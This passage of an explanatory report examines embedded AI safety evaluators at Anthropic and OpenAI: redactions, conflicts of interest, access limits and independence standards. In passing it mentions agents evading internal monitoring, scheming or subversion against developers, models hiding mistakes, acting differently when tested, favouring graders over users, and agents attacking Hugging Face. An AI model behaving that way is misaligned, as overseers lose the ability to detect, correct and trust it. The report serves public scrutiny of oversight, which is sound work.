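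METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, so AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

The inside access affected the result. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at their old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. They also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

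### What Anthropic removed

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the assessment and to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It did so at the top of the report, stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report also included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

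Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, because detailed training figures would help competitors. Amodei had also just asked the whole industry to slow down, and publishing information that speeds up research would have worked against his proposal. Confidential information shared with METR could also leak. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer would be right to consider the risk.

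The same explanation could be given for withholding almost anything about how Anthropic does its research, including facts that would embarrass the company without helping a rival. METR's descriptions reduce this problem by showing readers what kind of evidence is missing and how much it mattered. But METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so the descriptions cannot remove the problem entirely.

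METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which was one of its more important findings. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. A government deciding how quickly it must act would want to examine that analysis because, for example, a shortage of computing power would slow progress in a different way than a shortage of good research ideas.

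The redactions also limit what readers can learn from the main estimate. The public analysis allows any value from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's reasons for settling near 2 depend partly on material that Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that its full case was stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to conclude from it. Ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for unconscious bias, as it did when auditors judged ambiguous accounts in Moore's experiments.

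Other people could read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz wished that Anthropic had removed less but accepted that there would be no report without the redactions. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's reading. Either a wider readership or a second evaluator would help more than a longer list of what was missing.

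### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic's earlier terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all of METR, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. The review, published on 20 October, was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, however, because an evaluator may tone down a draft to avoid provoking it.

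The review appeared five days after Anthropic announced new terms, but METR had agreed to do it under the old ones. Under the new terms, six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports but kept the power to require redactions, so it can no longer block an unfavorable report, though the published version may have large parts removed.

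Deeper access may widen those gaps in the evidence. METR ran a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In November, by contrast, the most important evidence was largely missing. The subject was more sensitive, because a company's rivals would want figures on how it speeds up its research. A group that tests a public model can publish nearly everything it learns. It would learn more by studying how the company trains its models, but it would have to keep more of that secret.

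Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests. METR has the expertise, but outsiders cannot repeat an analysis without the data. Anthropic said in October that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work, so Solaiman's employer has an interest in how these arrangements develop.

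### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had published its own view of the acceleration in August, in a 186-page risk report. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026) quotes the threshold for AI-assisted research in the company's safety policy as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

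METR also read the private version, and Brinsa describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

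The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is below 2 and Anthropic had a reason to think the true number was lower still. But the two figures differ by only 1.5 per cent, and nobody can measure acceleration that precisely. METR's own estimate of progress had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By leaving out its doubt, Anthropic gave the public a firm answer to a question it considered open.

The answer also depends on what the company counts. Suppose AI had already made research 10 per cent faster during the earlier period that METR used for comparison. Progress at 1.9 times that pace would be about 2.1 times the pace without AI, above the threshold. But if a fifth of the acceleration since then had other causes, the speed-up due to AI alone would be about 1.9, below the threshold. A developer that writes the threshold, chooses the measure and reports the result can therefore pass its own test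 using only accurate numbers.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its larger assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a separate post, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

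Anthropic had made the general trend public. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) states that the August report credited Claude with writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. In September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that research was at least 1.5 times as fast. The public did not know how close Anthropic's private figures were to the threshold.

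This comparison makes a stronger case for embedded evaluation than the estimate of 1.9 does. Readers of METR's forecasts have to trust its interpretation of data they can't see, but comparing two versions of a document takes much less judgement, and Anthropic could easily point out a misquotation. The comparison also directly addresses the problem Amodei described in September, that Anthropic still chose what to include in its reports on its own models and what to omit.

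### Free tokens and shared donors

Four days after Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the answer was no, partly on financial grounds. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, and Gyges traced some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI.

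| Support | Connection with Anthropic | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | None, since METR refuses it | Chan and Huamani |
| Free tokens and access to models | Direct | METR |
| About $71 million in commitments, raised in the six months to August 2026 | Depends on the donor | METR |
| $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation | Indirect, because Coefficient Giving funded the programme | Gyges |
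| Early grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began | Indirect, because they came from Coefficient Giving under its former name, Open Philanthropy | Gyges |

The tokens are the only direct support from Anthropic in the table. An evaluator needs some free use of a model to test it, just as a product laboratory may need to borrow a product. METR reports that it also uses tokens from AI companies for research and engineering, which is closer to a general subsidy. During the Anthropic assessment, it used the tokens mostly to analyse data. Gyges thinks the tokens METR accepts may be worth millions of dollars. At that value, replacing them would be expensive, though METR's recent fundraising would help it pay.

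The claims about donors are weaker evidence of dependence. METR's announcements confirm that it began inside the Alignment Research Center and planned its separation in 2023. The claim that money passed from Coefficient Giving through RAND to METR rests on Gyges' account. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money with the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if all $10 million were part of the $71 million METR raised in 2026, it would be only 14 per cent of the total.

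A shared donor could bias a report in Anthropic's favour only if the donor cared about the effect on its shares and METR expected a harsh report to reduce its grants. But people who give money to prevent an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be pleased by an evaluator that ignores warning signs, and might even prefer alarming findings. A bias towards alarm would be more relevant to METR's November result, which described rapid progress towards AI that can improve itself, although Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

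METR's large reserves make it less dependent on any one company. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees. If each cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, $71 million would support them for about five years.

But METR still depends on developers for access. It plans to spend its new funding on risk assessments, on tracking how far AI is improving itself, and on studying how companies monitor their models. Much of that work requires developers' cooperation. If Anthropic denied METR access, the group could still pay its staff but would struggle to do some of what it had promised its donors. It can reduce this risk by working with other developers, including OpenAI.

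### Friends, offices and future employers

Gyges' most serious objection concerns personal relationships between METR's staff and people at AI companies. In an earlier report, METR disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

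That may overstate the case. Accounting rules concentrate on family members and financial interests, and an ordinary friendship does not automatically disqualify an auditor. But sharing an office can influence evaluators in ways that a ban on fees cannot prevent. After years of having lunch with people, evaluators find it harder to accuse them of carelessness and easier to believe their explanation of a doubtful result. Moore's auditors favored a hypothetical company even though they had no friends there.

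Gyges also points to Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees previously held senior positions at Coefficient Giving. These links show how small the field is, but they do not establish that Karnofsky has any say over METR's reports or current funding.

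In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extended the argument to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had just published a letter asking AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between these organisations, AI companies, and donors linked to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has put much of its money into reducing risks from AI. Staff moved freely among the forum's organisations, the AI companies, and the donors.

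Two careers in the essay illustrate different kinds of ties, neither involving Anthropic. Page Hedley worked at OpenAI before co-founding Guidelight, an evaluator that might judge OpenAI. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. That link between two evaluators matters mainly if readers count agreement between METR and Transluce as two separate opinions.

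An evaluator's future job prospects may matter more than past jobs. Someone on a nonprofit salary could probably earn far more at Anthropic, especially with the company about to sell shares to the public. Unlike a grant to METR, a job offer would directly benefit the person who may be writing the report. An evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it would have a clear conflict of interest, even if METR had none. The simplest remedy would be for that person to leave the project. If nobody else had the necessary skills, METR could disclose the discussions and have a colleague check the work.

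METR's policy for such cases tells staff to write down the full details of any conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. Staff should then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman quotes the test with approval but applies it to the whole field, asking how readers would react if oil company shareholders funded the charities that set up environmental inspectors, and staff moved between all of them.

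METR and Bak-Coleman disagree partly about the purpose of the test. METR's policy deals with individuals, whom METR can move to other work. Bak-Coleman objects to the structure, which would remain even if every evaluator had sold every share. He anticipates the reply that some donors have already moved their Anthropic stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that independence also depends on whether the public believes in it.

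Bak-Coleman's point about legitimacy is fair, but it does not show how accurate METR's findings are. Bak-Coleman does not compare them with findings from evaluators without the same ties, and such a comparison would be hard to make. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at AI companies or at organisations that the same donors support. Excluding all of them would remove the ties but also much of the expertise. Government institutes and universities could supply some evaluators with different backgrounds, as AISI did for Mythos Preview.

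### Findings that Anthropic might not welcome

METR has criticised Anthropic in public several times. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its argument.

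Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. In its May review, METR said the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all the work. Six months later, METR's own estimate suggested that something like this was happening.

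After this criticism, and perhaps because of it, Anthropic gave METR more access. By August METR was inside the company examining the same subject, and in October Anthropic gave up its veto. The unwelcome report did not visibly reduce METR's chances of being invited back. One example cannot show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a product launch, but it should make METR's staff less afraid to disagree again.

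It is less clear that the November assessment was unwelcome. Amodei had called for slower progress, so the finding that his own company was speeding up was awkward for him. But Anthropic was planning to sell its shares later that month, in an offering that Chan and Huamani wrote could be the largest ever, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. The finding also supported Amodei's argument that AI was increasingly building AI. METR's statements about the early warning threshold and the wording of the August report are clearer signs of independence, because Anthropic had much less to gain from them.

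Readers also cannot tell from published criticism what METR left out or softened, and METR might not know either if the influence was unconscious. Its disclosures help because they let critics look for a pattern. Gyges, for example, took the evidence about social ties and Constellation from METR itself, and praised its candour while objecting to its role.

### What METR claimed to be

Some of the criticism concerns Amodei's comparison with banking. Bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic can ask it to leave. Gyges thought METR should have publicly corrected the comparison, and that a group of about 35 people could not keep track of a company of thousands.

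METR had earlier been more modest about its role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" and had not claimed to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. It was willing to help governments or other auditors carry out evaluations that METR had designed. The statement answers the charge that METR had always presented itself as a regulator, but it does not correct what Amodei wrote in September because it predates the embedded work.

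The number of people limits any wider role for METR. With two and a half people, METR studied one question in depth. It could not also have checked each new model, followed every internal incident and confirmed that Anthropic was keeping all its safety commitments, which is closer to what Amodei proposed. Six people with permanent access could do more, but they would still have to choose what to examine, and would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them about much of what they had not thought to ask.

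## OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Before the work began, OpenAI and its embedded evaluators agreed on much of what the evaluators would examine. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research specialises in AI models that deceive their developers, and Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

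### The four agreements

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training and monitoring records, conversations with some staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
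| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix faults | Access to models' internal workings, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |

Apollo planned to send six people for four months, or about two years of work for one person. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about a quarter as much work. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce intends to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR has provisionally agreed to retest OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

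Goodfire's job is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful as a check on OpenAI because most of the findings go to people who work there.

### What the assessors may publish

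Apollo plans two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

The limit is tighter for what Apollo learns from conversations with staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's careless or mistaken remark. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and nobody had written the warning down, OpenAI could keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

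Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar redaction terms but adds a ban on publishing results about models otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. It will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

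OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before the public learned of them. Such a delay is sensible for a monitoring flaw that someone could exploit, but it could also postpone an awkward finding until after a product launch.

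Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR also refuses fees from AI companies. Money therefore matters less in these two agreements than OpenAI's control over access and evidence. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Reuters found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought editorial restrictions when negotiating with evaluators. OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

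### How OpenAI handled outside tests before

Most of OpenAI's earlier outside tests examined a particular model around the time of its release. In 2024, METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o only after its text version was public, according to the *GPT-4o system card*. The following year, OpenAI gave METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs early versions of o3 and candidates for its final release, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

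Evaluators with early access did not always have enough time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days for tests that had previously taken months. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to greater efficiency, including automated tests. That month TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR also said it had had relatively little time with o3 and another new model, o4-mini. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, so the rushed tests may have understated what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

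OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company offered all of these testers cash, usage credits or both, and that some declined. It also said that payment never depended on the result, and that OpenAI reviewed and approved the testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

Under the contract extracts published with that explanation, OpenAI had more power than it would need to check for errors. Testers had to get written approval before publishing research based on their work. OpenAI treated output from unreleased models as confidential, including unreleased versions of public models. A tester that found worse behaviour in an early version could therefore need permission to describe it even after the finished model came out. The terms of the agreement were also confidential.

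The 2026 agreements are better in several ways. The assessors can study training and internal use, and Apollo has months for its work. Apollo and Transluce can describe their restrictions publicly, and OpenAI, which used to approve their publications, now requests redactions instead. But OpenAI still chooses the assessors and decides how much they may see.

### Questions outside the agreed scope

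An evaluator that fully controls its report can still publish only what it was able to investigate. METR's agreement, for example, covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase does not cover other runs.

Suppose a developer has completed 12 training runs, and in three of them the model learned to hide its mistakes. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking an affected one. If the evaluator examines four at random, the chance that at least one is affected rises to about 75 per cent. A developer that knows which runs went wrong can reduce the chance to zero by choosing an unaffected run for the evaluator, whose report on that run may still be accurate.

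There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. The largest run is a sensible place to start, and choosing by size leaves less room to pick a flattering example. But a clean result would be weak evidence about the smaller runs.

Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal models, which limits the public record in a different way. If only a version that OpenAI kept for its own staff deceived its users, Transluce could tell the board committee but not the public. Readers of a reassuring report on released models might assume that it covered everything Transluce had tested.

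Some subjects appear to be missing from all four agreements. None of the assessors has the job of measuring how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, a question METR studied at Anthropic. The agreements also do not appear to cover whether managers keep the company's safety commitments, which Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check. OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and a limited scope is reasonable for a pilot. But readers may mistake four reports on subjects OpenAI chose for a general verdict on the company.

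Publishing data can help answer questions that no agreement covers. A few days after announcing the assessors, OpenAI released data on how well its successive base models predicted unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used the data to calculate that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR did not need to work inside OpenAI to calculate this, and other researchers can check the result.

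### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman had pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce said its own access was not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

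Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Employees may also be unwilling to raise a complaint if the company knows about the conversation.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no established standards and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the approved list. OpenAI also has fair reasons to restrict Slack, which probably contains customers' information, personal matters and plans unrelated to safety, but those reasons applied equally in September, when Altman made the pledge.

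Mowshowitz considered all four groups good choices and was glad that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but he concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House Accord, which he thought plausible, but it did not mention the September pledge. He hoped that the pilots would lead to fuller access, since even well-chosen evaluators can lack the access they need.

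### What Apollo says the work requires

Before the pilot began, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model come too late. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo added that tests of the final version could not have caught that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

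In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the group listed four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods used to align or control it:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests found no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect a model reasoning about it.

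An embedded evaluator would then try to confirm or disprove each claim. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the work might accomplish little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings barely influenced the developer's decisions.

The pilot matches this plan on paper. It covers all four claims, and OpenAI promised computing power and a wide range of records. Six people for four months is a serious commitment. It is too early to judge how much weight to give the findings. Access was the weak point from the start, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

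By early December the two sides were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also objected to what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was not enough to assess the agreed claims.

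OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and records for the first stage, so there may have been an honest misunderstanding. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right. Apollo cannot tell whether models attempted subversion during internal use by examining part of one model's training. It would need records of that use. Examining one part is also not enough to check the claim about training, which covers more than that part.

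The public learned about this dispute early because Apollo was free to discuss its limits. The contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 would have made that much harder. Chen's response also shows how speaking out can hurt an evaluator, since Apollo has to negotiate its access with a company that has just said it is disappointed in Apollo's conduct.

### Investors, customers and past work

Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, so a rival partly owns one of OpenAI's evaluators. A harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic win customers, but Anthropic also gains as a shareholder if Goodfire keeps a large customer happy, which would favour a lenient report. The stake could bias Goodfire in either direction, and probably has little effect on its findings unless Anthropic has influence over the work. OpenAI has a more practical reason for concern, since it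 is showing the inside of its models to a company that a competitor partly owns.

OpenAI may have created a stronger tie. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners know that the company they are helping might one day make them a better offer.

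Some assessors also have products that the pilots could promote. Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI, which is valuable advertising to other customers. Apollo advertises a monitoring product called Watcher, and might gain business if readers concluded that developers' own monitoring was inadequate. Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, but Transluce is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who would profit.

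Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on some of the methods relevant to its assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint studies of training designed to prevent scheming and of how models change when they know they are being watched. People may find it harder to criticise an approach they helped to develop. However, the joint work included the unflattering finding that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour satisfying the automatic grader over following their users' instructions.

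OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Disclosure would help readers most if it covered investors and products as well as staff members' personal ties.

### The results so far

None of the four appears to have published findings from the new pilots by early December. The closest evidence comes from METR's earlier test of OpenAI's monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

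## Rules and funding schemes meant to protect independence

The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so strict entry rules might bring it business.

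Evaluators, researchers and legislators have all proposed rules to protect evaluators' independence. A developer can influence an evaluation by choosing the evaluator, controlling access, paying for the work, controlling publication and offering the prospect of more work. Few of the proposals address all five.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, published by the AI Evaluator Forum on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the other founding members and notes that the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU, has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

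Adan and colleagues explain that an evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and should ideally be able to examine its internal workings.

The AEF-1 standard bars the developer from "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" but allows the developer to pay the evaluator. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applies in each public report and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

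SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information. Developers cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers if redactions materially affect its conclusions. Evaluators must publish a conflict of interest policy, follow it, and disclose the conflicts relevant to each evaluation.

These terms limit a developer's power over publication more than its other powers. But a report can comply with the redaction rule and still leave readers unable to check its main conclusion. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is an example, since Anthropic's reason for the redactions would probably satisfy the rule.

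AEF-1 also lets the developer choose any evaluator that meets the conditions and drop it afterwards. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard assumes an evaluator has enough access to be worth assessing, so it does not help a group that the developer has turned away.

### Job offers, relatives and donors

After Bak-Coleman's first essay on the Forum's ties to industry, people involved in the project pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He replied on 3 December 2026 with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which lists the standard's loopholes. He also complained that the standard runs to 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the main policy for medical journals takes about one page.

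His first objection is that AEF-1's checklist asks only whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer a month ago, just finished consulting for it, or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks about ties from the previous 48 months.

During the autumn assessment, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the talks elsewhere, which the question did not require. Bak-Coleman learned of them from that disclosure. He also found that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's earlier job.

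AEF-1 also offers weak protection against competitors' influence, because it bans control only by the developer under test. OpenAI could control a group that evaluates Anthropic, provided the group disclosed any shares OpenAI held in it. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI, would likewise only have to be disclosed. Two American heart associations have stricter rules for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them.

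AEF-1's rules on shares extend to an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependants. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister before testing it. No question on the checklist would reveal this. The evaluator also fears that the company will not invite him back after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure, and he is right, because a standard for one evaluation does not limit whom the developer chooses for the next.

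His last objection is that the Forum's standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some evaluators disclose more than they have to. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and it received over five times as much from employees of Anthropic, a leading rival, as from OpenAI's own. That doesn't mean the donors want anything in return, but a reader of the assessment would want to know. The figures cover only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they exclude former employees and outside investors, even those with large stakes.

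AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and a careful evaluator would report a job offer or a sister's shares under it. But Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist has no questions prompting evaluators to disclose such interests, and that adding a few would fix this. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly by 5 December, two days after the essay came out.

### The open letter's five conditions

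The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run organisations that could do the work of embedded evaluators. The letter's conditions would have changed some of the arrangements made that autumn.

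| Condition | Effect on the 2026 arrangements |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, are not owned or governed by one, and take no payment that depends on their findings | Accenture would not qualify while it sells Claude |
| Developers use several evaluators, who may report disagreements | Anthropic and OpenAI each have several |
| Evaluators publish methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Developers may redact only for listed reasons, such as security and intellectual property | METR's redacted assessment probably complies. OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models is harder to justify |
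| Developers do not retaliate, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding | Neither company is known to have guaranteed this |
| Evaluators get the same access as senior staff doing similar work, including private conversations | Apollo's list of approved employees falls short |

The fourth condition comes closest to addressing repeat business. But the letter does not specify how to guarantee the funding, and an evaluator with secure funding can still lose its access. Even if all five conditions were met, the developer would still choose the evaluators.

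### Terms for auditors

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI auditing borrow more from financial auditing. An auditor would use confidential information to examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole and check the company's claims about them. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

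The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that might carry out the audits.

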